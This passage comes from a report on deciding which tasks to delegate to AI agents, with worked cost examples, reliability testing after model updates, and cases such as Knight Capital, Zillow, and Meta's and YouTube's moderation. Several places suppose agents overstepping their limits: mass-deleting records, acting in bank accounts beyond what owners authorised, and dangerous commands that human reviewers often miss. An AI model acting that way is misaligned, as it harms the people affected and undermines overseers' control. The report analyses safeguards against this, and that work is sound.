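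Tests of single attempts can also understate the risk from someone who keeps trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) distinguishes tasks where an agent must start over after a failed attempt from tasks where it keeps its progress. The same distinction applies to a fraudster attacking the refund agent. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a fraudster who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a higher chance if they learn from each refusal. A limit on attempts per customer would help more than another month of tests.

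### When the model or the setting changes

All this evidence applies to one agent handling one mix of cases. Suppose the shop tested its agent on 850 claims in spring, when 5 per cent were for unwanted gifts, and the share rises to 40 per cent in January. The test included only about 42 gift claims, so even if the agent got every one right, its error rate on them could be 7 per cent. Li and colleagues show how to reweight test results for a new mix, but only if the testers know how the two mixes differ. If the new cases include a kind that the test lacked, even an error-free test puts no limit on the agent's error rate for that kind.

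A new model can weaken the evidence even when it is better on average. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive versions of several models the same instructions for grading search results. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with human graders fell from 56 to 36 per cent on one set of results. With different instructions, the same change raised agreement from 39 to 45 per cent. An updated version of Google's Gemini Flash Lite did better on average but got wrong 5.7 per cent of the cases the old version had got right.

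The shop can't save effort by retesting only the cases most likely to go wrong, because nobody has a reliable way to pick them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested possible ways across several updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while comparing the old and new versions worked better for code and harder mathematics.

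*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) showed that a forecast can be too optimistic if it assumes that a model known to be better deserves at least the trust its predecessor had earned. In an invented example, a firm thinks its old agent was equally likely to be faultless or to fail once in 100 cases. The new agent is faultless if the old one was, and otherwise fails once in 1,000 cases, so it can't be worse. The new agent then passes 500 tests without an error.

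If the firm starts from its beliefs about the old agent, it will calculate a failure rate of about one in 15,000, when the correct figure is about one in 2,600. Five hundred clean tests almost rule out an agent that fails once in 100 cases, but an agent that fails once in 1,000 would pass them 61 per cent of the time. By relying on its old beliefs, the firm tests for a fault that the new agent doesn't have and overlooks a smaller fault that it might have.

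*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as the supplier changes its model and reinstating it only after new tests, with no exceptions for the top two risk tiers. This is safe, but the work stops on a date the supplier chooses. If the supplier allows it, the organisation can keep the old version running while the new one decides the same cases without acting on them. IMDA suggests a lighter review for reworded instructions and a full one for a new model or greater autonomy. It also lists changes to the agent's tools, the business, the law or the agent's performance as reasons to review the agent again.

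### Five tasks

The figures below are invented. The shop is worth $500,000 and has decided that no single fault may cost it more than $10,000.

**Refunds under $50.** The payment system pays only to the original card and stops at $3,000 a day. On the worst day, the agent would pay 75 wrong refunds of $40 each. The shop would recover half the money and spend $5 on each case, for a lasting loss of 3,000 × 0.5 + 75 × 5 = $1,875. The evening accounts would normally reveal the fault, but if nobody looked for five days, the loss would be $9,375. No law requires a person to make these decisions. In the test for tacit content, the clerks had knowledge they couldn't explain, but only about claims with photographs. If a month of trial decisions confirms that the agent gets 1.2 per cent of the other claims wrong, within the shop's limit of 2 per cent, the shop lets the agent pay those claims and sends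 the ones with photographs to a clerk.

**Deleting customer records.** The shop has 40,000 records worth about $5 each, and the obvious login would let the agent delete them all with one command. Nobody has tested the backup, so the shop has to assume it doesn't work. The loss would be $200,000, 20 times the limit, however accurate the agent is on ordinary days.

The shop therefore splits the task. The agent marks records for deletion and gives a reason, and a clerk approves the list each week. After a 14-day hold, a separate program deletes at most 100 records a week, using a login the agent doesn't have. If the clerk approved everything, the shop could lose $500 a week and reach the limit in 20 weeks. So a manager compares a sample with the original requests every quarter, before the loss can exceed $6,500.

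**Permanently banning an account.** An online marketplace bans 500 sellers a month for fraud. If an agent made the decisions and 2 per cent were wrong, ten honest sellers would be banned each month. Suppose four of them appeal and win, and the other six each lose $20,000 of yearly profit. Each month's wrongful bans would then do $120,000 of harm, nearly all of it to people outside the company. Those losses would not appear in the company's accounts, and it would learn of a mistake only if the seller appealed.

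The task is unacceptable because the ban is permanent, so the marketplace lets the agent suspend an account for up to three days and leaves the ban to a reviewer, who reads the evidence itself and any reply from the seller. At 15 minutes a case and $30 an hour, the reviews cost $3,750 a month. If the reviewer catches seven of the ten errors and appeals correct the same share of the rest, the harm from wrongful bans falls to $36,000. The suspensions cost the ten honest sellers a total of about $1,600. But if the reviewer caught only 13.6 per cent, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, about $104,000 of harm would remain. The marketplace has to measure the reviewer's catch rate before it relies on this arrangement.

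A set point in a chemical plant is the target value for a control system, such as the temperature of a reactor. An agent that adjusted it 20 times a day might save $200,000 a year in energy. A bad enough change could start a runaway reaction and kill people, perhaps before an operator could respond.

Testing can't settle this question. At 20 changes a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean a disaster about every 14 years. Showing that the rate was no higher than that would take 41 years of failure-free operation with the same model. A simulator could run the trials faster, but they would be evidence only to the extent that it reproduced the real reactor, including the reactor's rare faults.

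The plant therefore makes this a conditional exclusion, which ends once a separate safety system is in place. The agent must be unable to alter that system, which must keep the temperature within a range where engineers have shown every value and every rate of change to be safe. The worst result would then be a spoiled batch worth $30,000, and the plant could gather useful evidence in months. Until the system is in place, the agent can read the sensors and record what it would have done.

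An agent that drafts a shop's monthly accounts can read the ledger and write to a folder of drafts, but it can't change the ledger or send anything. Without the agent, an accountant takes ten hours to prepare the accounts at $50 an hour and makes a $5,000 mistake one month in 100, so the expected cost is $550 a month. Suppose the agent makes such a mistake one month in ten, and the accountant catches nine out of ten of these mistakes by comparing the draft with bank statements and earlier months.

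If checking takes four hours, the cost is $2 for the agent, $200 for checking, $45 for redoing failed drafts and $50 for missed errors, or $297 in all. Bara advises teams to budget 30 to 60 per cent of the original human effort for reviewing this kind of work. Even at 60 per cent, the total would be $397. The shop allows the task, but the accountant still approves the accounts before anyone relies on them.

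### The cost of refusing

Keeping a task from an agent has drawbacks too, though they seldom appear in incident reports. If the shop didn't delegate the 850 monthly refund claims that lack photographs, its clerks would spend about 85 hours a month on them, at six minutes each, at a cost of $2,550. Customers would wait longer for their money. The shop wouldn't gain accuracy either, since the clerks made three mistakes in the 200 claims of the second test, or 1.5 per cent. A fair comparison is between the agent and the people who would actually do the work, including when they are tired or behind.

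Delay can also break the law, because EU data protection rules normally give a firm one month to act on a customer's request to erase their data. If the shop leaves the whole task to one busy clerk, a backlog of requests may do more harm than a few wrongly marked records that the shop can restore during the hold.

The cost of not using an agent is easiest to overlook when nobody would otherwise do the task. Suppose suppliers overcharge the shop by $3,000 a month and no one has time to check the invoices. An agent with read-only access finds half of the overcharges and raises 40 false alarms, which take a clerk five minutes each. The shop recovers $1,500 for $100 of the clerk's time. The agent would be a poor replacement for a careful bookkeeper, but it is worth using here because otherwise no one would check the invoices.

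A task that fails a gate guarding against ruin or death should not be handed to an agent, however much money that would save. At the chemical plant, saving $200,000 a year does not justify risking a runaway reaction. The managers can still use that figure to judge whether meeting the condition is worth the spending, since a $150,000 safety system would pay for itself in nine months. The argument changes only if the people now doing the task are more dangerous than the agent would be, because refusing to automate would then lose lives as well as money.

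### Who keeps the list

IMDA assigns the job of defining what agents may be used for to an organisation's leaders. At PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft reports, a "use case owner" confirms that a use is appropriate and remains accountable for it. A separate risk team advises on controls, and the developers watch for changes to the model. The same division of responsibility suits a list of exclusions. A senior manager who isn't judged on the savings from automation can own the list and its limits, while someone close to the work owns each entry.

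Bara proposes a register with columns for the type of task, its current level of autonomy, its owner, the evidence and the date of the last review. The owner is always a named person, since Bara thinks nobody has enough reason to maintain quality if accountability rests with a process. A column for what would reopen the decision makes it harder for a conditional exclusion to become permanent by neglect. For the five tasks, part of the register might look like this:

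| Task | Status | Owner | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds under $50 | Allowed, except claims with photographs | Head of customer service | A new model, a higher cap, or over 2 per cent wrong in a monthly sample |
| Deleting customer records | Split: a clerk approves the list | Head of security | A successful trial restoration of the backup |
| Permanent bans | Split: a reviewer decides | Head of seller relations | The reviewer misses over half of the planted errors |
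| Reactor set point | Conditional exclusion | Plant manager | Proof that the separate safety system works |
| Drafting monthly accounts | Allowed | Finance director | An error found after approval, or a new ledger system |

Under HAIF, a task moves up through four levels of autonomy after three, then five, then eight clean working cycles, which takes at least 32 weeks if a cycle lasts two weeks. It moves down at once after a critical error, after two cycles with too many errors, or when the team lacks time to review the work. Any team member can demote a task without approval. Bara wants demotion to be routine and free of stigma, because teams under pressure tend to delegate more and more.

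The framework has had no field trial, and Bara describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates. One weakness is that it counts cycles, and a cycle may contain very little evidence. At the third level, a new team checks only 20 per cent of the AI's output. If the AI produces 20 items a cycle, the team will have checked 32 items after eight cycles. By the 3/*n* rule, a clean record would still be consistent with an error rate of about 9 per cent, yet the task could move to the level with the least supervision. An organisation should set the number of checked cases instead of the number of cycles.

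HAIF's rules can also keep a task AI-restricted permanently. The AI's record can improve only through work at lower levels, but a task with serious consequences and no record is AI-restricted, so the AI can never start to build one. Letting the agent decide real cases without acting on them, as at the chemical plant, allows it to build that record.

Quick demotion also requires someone who can still do the work. In Bara's example of a software team, a developer admits they haven't written a certain kind of test from scratch in three months, and the team schedules a round of work without AI. The shop's accountant could likewise prepare one month's accounts by hand each year. That would cost about $250 more than using the agent, but the shop would learn whether its fallback still works before needing it.

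## Finance: stopping trading systems and taking back decisions

A fallback is useful only if somebody can also switch the automation off. Financial firms have faced this problem for decades because computers do much of their trading. The best-documented case is Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its software was a conventional program with fixed rules, but like an agent with a payment login, it could spend the firm's money faster than anyone could follow.

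### How 212 orders became four million trades

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders for the stock exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

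In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, the marker on an order that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

The programme began on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the customers' requests.

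Over 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reported a further charge of $143 million for damage to Knight's brand and competitive position.

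### The attempt to stop it

People noticed the problem almost at once. Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up at the opening. The head of the New York Stock Exchange said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes", according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), put the call at about 9:35 and reported that the exchange rang several times before deciding to shut the firm off. In the formula for lasting loss, the time to stop was much longer than the time to detect.

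Knight's staff spent those minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading. They went through eight sets of software, according to Bloomberg News. The unwanted shares were piling up in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares came from. The monitoring screen showed positions but not the limits on them, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

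At one point staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault, but here it made the fault worse, because incoming orders still carried the flag, which started Power Peg on those servers too once the new code was gone. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if that version can handle what the rest of the system now sends it.

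Traders at other firms asked why nobody had used an off-switch. One reason may be that Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. Fortune (2012) explained that market makers have to stay open unless there is a major error, while other high-speed traders can stop. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, they tried to repair the router first, while Knight lost millions every minute.

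### What an earlier stop might have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute. If Knight had lost money at a constant rate, which is an assumption, an earlier stop would have had these effects:

| Router stops at | Loss | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| 9:31 | $10 million | $450 million |
| 9:35, about when the exchange first called | $51 million | $409 million |
| 9:45 | $153 million | $307 million |
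| 10:15 | $460 million | – |

The true rate was not constant. An analysis described by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading on the exchange was only 12 per cent above normal in the first minute, but several times normal at its peak at 9:58. Knight also took much of its loss afterwards, when it had to sell the shares. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount, and a smaller holding would have been easier to sell. An early stop would therefore probably have saved more than the table suggests.

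An automatic limit could have acted sooner than any person. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares were collecting, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in under a second. Knight lost about 7 cents on each dollar of its final position, so a $2 million position would have cost it about $140,000. Even if a slow block had let through 100 times as much, the loss would have been about $14 million.

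A false alarm from such a block would have interrupted the account's legitimate uses. But Knight evidently thought automatic shutdown worthwhile elsewhere, because one of its trading groups had it for certain strategies. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems used leftover test data to quote prices to the market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

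Little of the loss was reversible. The exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 140 stocks it reviewed. Five days after the failure, Knight raised $400 million from a group of investors in exchange for most of the company.

### Limits on what a trading firm can send

American regulators responded to such failures by requiring limits on the software, not by returning trading to people. The most relevant limit, the market access rule, already existed when Knight's router failed. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 (Federal Register, 2010), and it applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange. It requires what this report calls permission limits. A broker must have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must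 certify them.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed its controls in 2011 and decided that they satisfied the rule. The reviewers listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, but they didn't consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Most of the checks on mistaken orders came before the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving it with those going in. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

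Firms still break the rule in ways that weaken its limits. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, lists the faults its examiners find. Some firms set limits so high for their business that they have little effect, or exempt certain kinds of order. Others raise a limit for a day without a process for lowering it again, or rely on a supplier's controls without understanding them. FINRA also distinguishes "hard" blocks from "soft" ones, which staff can lift after a review. A soft block is therefore an approval step, and FINRA recommends that a supervisor separately review the reasons staff give for releasing orders.

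These findings show that a firm can comply with the rule on paper by setting a limit that would stop nothing. They don't measure how many disasters the rule has prevented, because an order that a limit blocks rarely makes the news.

### Halting the market

The market access rule restrains one firm. Trading halts protect everyone else when prices move violently, whatever the cause. The SEC and the exchanges strengthened them after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two kinds are now in use:

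| Halt | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Limit up-limit down | One stock's price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average and stays there | No trades outside the band, then a pause of at least five minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 index falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close | A 15-minute halt at the first two levels; trading ends for the day at the third |

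Both kinds of halt stop people and software from trading for a fixed time, without anyone having to diagnose the problem first. Knight had no such mechanism of its own. In a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's bulletin, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, credited an earlier version of the single-stock halts with limiting Knight's effect on the market. But they did not save Knight, because they respond to prices rather than a firm's losses, and Knight could lose large sums on shares whose prices barely moved.

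The single-stock halts worked poorly on 24 August 2015. After a fall in Asian markets, many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, so traders struggled to value the exchange-traded funds that held them. The funds' prices dropped and set off halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Some came within a minute of trading opening or reopening, according to ICI, the trade body for investment funds. The safety devices had interacted in a way their designers had not planned, a kind of failure Charles Perrow described.

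The exchanges later changed how they set the first reference price for a stock that doesn't trade in the opening auction. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*, found that pauses then fell by more than 75 per cent. Many of the earlier pauses had probably been unnecessary, and the exchanges could correct this without abandoning pauses altogether.

Fears about Covid-19 set off the market-wide circuit breaker four times in eight trading days in March 2020. On 16 March the index fell past the 7 per cent threshold one second after the opening, before most of its stocks had begun to trade. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading and investment firms,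 so it was judging its members' own system. A study by the exchanges' global trade body, reported by Investment Executive, also found that prices stabilised on average, but that the gap between buying and selling prices widened afterwards, making trading more expensive.

Nobody can know how those days would have gone without a halt. On three of the four, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. A halt gives people 15 minutes to think, which is valuable if panic or a software fault is driving prices down but can't help much if the news really is bad.

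### Zillow leaves the business

Knight's staff couldn't stop their system when they wanted to, whereas Zillow, an American property website, chose to close a working business. Its Zillow Offers service used algorithms to forecast house prices, bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and resold them. Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would wind the service down (Zillow, 2021). Rich Barton, its chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

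To make money, Zillow had to predict what a home would sell for three to six months later. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, the company gave a tolerance of two percentage points either way on the service's results per home. Results fell outside that range in both directions as the pandemic first froze the housing market and then pushed prices up at record speed.

The error was expensive because Zillow could not check each forecast until it resold the home. In the third quarter of 2021, the number of homes it owned rose from 3,142 to 9,790, according to GeekWire. By the time Zillow learned from resale prices that it had paid too much, it had made the same kind of mistake thousands of times. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home it held at the end of the quarter.

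In October, Zillow stopped signing contracts to buy homes until the end of the year and blamed a backlog of renovations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). In November it made the pause permanent and gave forecasting as the reason. It still had to buy homes it had already agreed to take, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on those homes. As it wound the business down, Zillow laid off about a quarter of its staff, some 2,000 people according to Fortune (2022).

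Zillow's failure is weaker evidence against algorithms than it first appears, because human buyers might also have misjudged the pandemic market, and the company was short of people to renovate houses. Its mistake was buying so many homes based on forecasts that could all be wrong together. Zillow could afford to stop buying homes because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments and a profitable advertising business. It also didn't need anyone to take over the forecasting, since homeowners could still sell in the usual way.

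### Commonwealth Bank keeps its staff

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" for incoming calls. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. But the bank still needed people to answer the phone, and it reversed the plan.

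The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that staff instead saw calls increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union accused the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank reversed the cuts and confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the 45 roles redundant. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review, reported that the bank had conceded that workloads had risen. The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised and would let the staff stay or take voluntary redundancy.

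The union had an interest in the result, but the bank's concession supports the main point of the union's account. Both sides could still have been right about the bot. If calls would otherwise have risen by 5,000 a week and the bot handled 2,000 of them, it would have saved work, but staff would still have had 3,000 more calls a week to answer. The bank needed to know how many calls still reached staff, and the staff answering them knew before the bank did.

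The bank reversed the job cuts, but there is no sign that it switched off the bot. The reversal kept the 45 people as a fallback. If they had already left, the bank would have had to hire and train replacements while callers waited. The union challenged the cuts early enough that an apology and a change of plan could repair most of the damage.

### Banks and agents in 2026

There are few documented cases of banks withdrawing their own agents in 2026. This doesn't show that such withdrawals are rare, because banks have little reason to publicise a failed internal project. Most public reports concern customers' agents.

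In October 2026 large American banks found personal AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) explains that customers had often given an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said within a week that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Authorised connections can still read balances. This split keeps outside agents away from the less reversible task, since a customer can recover from a wrong balance more easily than from a wrong payment.

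Banks say they can't reliably tell what a customer has authorised from what an agent has done on its own. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) quotes Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards. He thinks banks are right to restrict agents until verifiable digital credentials can identify each agent and what its owner has allowed it to do. The ban looks conditional, and *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that banks are exploring controlled access. Credentials would identify an agent's owner, but an authorised agent can still pay the wrong person, so Bank of America is also working with agent developers on rules for who bears the loss.

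## Content moderation: moving between machine and human review

Content moderation is the work of finding and removing posts, videos and accounts that break a platform's rules. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), users of Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, produced hundreds of billions of items in that quarter, and Meta removed less than 1 per cent of them. Nobody could read that much, so software scans it and either removes an item or passes it to a human reviewer. Many moderation mistakes never lead to a complaint, whereas a bank customer who loses money to a wrong payment will usually complain.

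### Two kinds of error

A moderator can err by removing a post that follows the rules or by leaving up one that breaks them. Much moderation software consists of classifiers, which score each post for how likely it is to break a rule, and the platform acts on posts that score above a threshold it chooses. Suppose 200 posts in 10,000 break the rules. With a low threshold, the software removes 180 of them, along with 120 permitted posts. With a high threshold, it removes 120 of them and 20 permitted posts. The share of removals that are correct, which Meta calls "enforcement precision", rises from 60 to 86 per cent, while the number of bad posts left up rises from 20 to 80. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both.

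Someone whose post is removed has a reason to appeal, and if a reviewer restores it, the platform quickly learns that the removal was wrong. People who write harmful posts don't appeal when those posts stay up, so the platform depends on other users to report them. To estimate how much it misses, Meta has a sample of content labelled and calculates "prevalence", the share of views that go to rule-breaking content.

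### YouTube sends its reviewers home

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software sent suspect videos to human reviewers, who cleared millions of them each quarter. When Covid-19 kept most reviewers at home in 2020, the company could either remove only what the remaining staff had time to check, or let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that it chose the second option, knowing that some videos that broke no rules would also be removed. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

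The removal figures below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the appeal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
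| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos restored | about 40,000 | 161,000 |

Uploaders appealed against almost the same share of removals as before, but they won twice as often. This is good evidence that removals had become less accurate, though it doesn't show how many were wrong. The 161,000 restored videos were 1.4 per cent of all removals, which is a minimum for the error rate because many people with a good case never appeal. Applying the 50 per cent success rate to every removal would give 5.7 million mistakes, probably far too many, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Appeals are therefore a more reliable guide to changes in accuracy than to accuracy itself. The counts can also be wrong. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 the company corrected an appeals total that had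 included appeals against other actions, such as age restrictions.

The episode resembles an experiment because reviewers left for a reason unrelated to how well the software worked. But YouTube also told the software to use broader criteria, and people may have uploaded different videos during lockdown, so the figures show the combined effect of all these changes.

One benefit of automation was speed. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, said that 44 per cent of the removed videos had no views, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). The same article cites a Financial Times report from September 2020 that YouTube was returning to human moderators. Claire Wardle, co-founder of the non-profit First Draft, told the newspaper that software had become good at detecting violence and pornography but struggled with material such as a rambling three-hour conspiracy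 video, which even people find hard to judge.

YouTube could return to human review because it still had its reviewers. As they came back, it assigned them to the areas where they would make the most difference. It had put extra staff on appeals in advance, and the appeals revealed the problem within one quarter. It had also kept most mistakes reversible. If no person had reviewed a video, YouTube issued a "strike", which can lead to a creator losing their channel, only when it was very confident. But a news clip restored after a week has still lost most of its audience.

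### Meta limits its filters

Meta chose to reduce its automated moderation. On 7 January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters, which had scanned for every kind of violation, would focus on illegal and severe ones, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, the company would wait for a user to report a post. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as adding that Meta would require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed anything.

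Meta gave mistaken removals as its reason. It had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Politics also mattered. Donald Trump was about to return to the presidency, and Zuckerberg described the recent elections as a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. On the same day, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Because looser rules also reduce removals, the results are harder to interpret.

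YouTube had given work back to trained reviewers, but Meta mostly relied on its users to find lesser violations. Meta also planned to add staff to review appeals, as EFF, an American digital rights group, noted. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes until it could improve them, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal.

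Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75 per cent. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* pointed out that Meta had not explained how it calculated the first figure. A platform can halve its mistakes just by removing half as much, and Meta's removals of hateful posts fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

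The share of removals that were wrong is a better measure of accuracy. In the first worldwide figure Meta published, for the third quarter of 2025, that share was about one in ten. This is the lower end of the range it had given for December 2024, so accuracy may have improved much less than the American figures suggest, though the two estimates may not cover quite the same content. Based on the counts in Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, one in ten came to more than 52 million wrongful removals in three months.

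Meta reported little change in the prevalence of most types of harmful content, though violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception. The later figures in this table come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Quarter | Share of views on Facebook | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
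| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher (no figure given) | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New reviewer training and workflows, which affected how samples were labelled |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The last figure is about three times the first, but they aren't directly comparable because in 2025 Meta changed how its reviewers labelled samples. In March 2026 it said that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence. The strongest evidence that the policy had a downside comes from Meta itself, which attributed the rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its attempt to make fewer mistakes.

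A platform-wide average also can't show who sees the extra harmful content. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions, had recommended that Meta track attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic posts. Meta declined, citing limited resources.

### What happens when a platform waits for reports

The Board's criticism of the January decision was mainly about procedure. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, published in April 2025, found that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had not said publicly what it had done, if anything, to check their effect on human rights. The Board also asked whether less automated detection would do more harm in some countries than others, especially those in armed conflict. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objected that user reports depend on individual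 judgment and on how consistently people use the reporting tools, and are generally less reliable than automated enforcement.

Reporting also fails if nobody acts properly on the report. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an image of a Jewish man laughing with the devil, with a caption blaming Jews for every "evil force" on the planet. Another user reported it, but Meta removed it only after the Oversight Board took up the case, according to the Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*. One case can't show how often this happens. The Board had asked Meta to publish accuracy figures that people could compare across languages and regions, and in 2026 it was still waiting for the data.

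Severe threats could also go unnoticed, even though Meta still meant to look for them itself. In a case the Oversight Board decided in June 2026, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* recounts that a closer review began after she complained to Meta employees she knew, an option most people who receive threats don't have.

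### Back to automation

While Meta was restricting its older filters, it was also testing large language models as reviewers. By spring 2025 the models were clearing posts from the review queue when they had high confidence that nothing was wrong. In March 2026, Meta (2026) said it would introduce more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It reported that in early tests one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes.

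The new plan only partly reversed Meta's 2025 decision. That decision had cut back automated detection of lesser violations, while the new plan automated more of the judging of suspect posts after they were detected.

By June 2026, language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and the company planned to exceed 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Some headlines misreported this as a plan to replace 90 per cent of review staff. The Financial Times expected savings of billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputed that cost was the reason. It said the models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and caught 10 per cent more violations. An insider replied that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that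 there was too little oversight for such a fast change.

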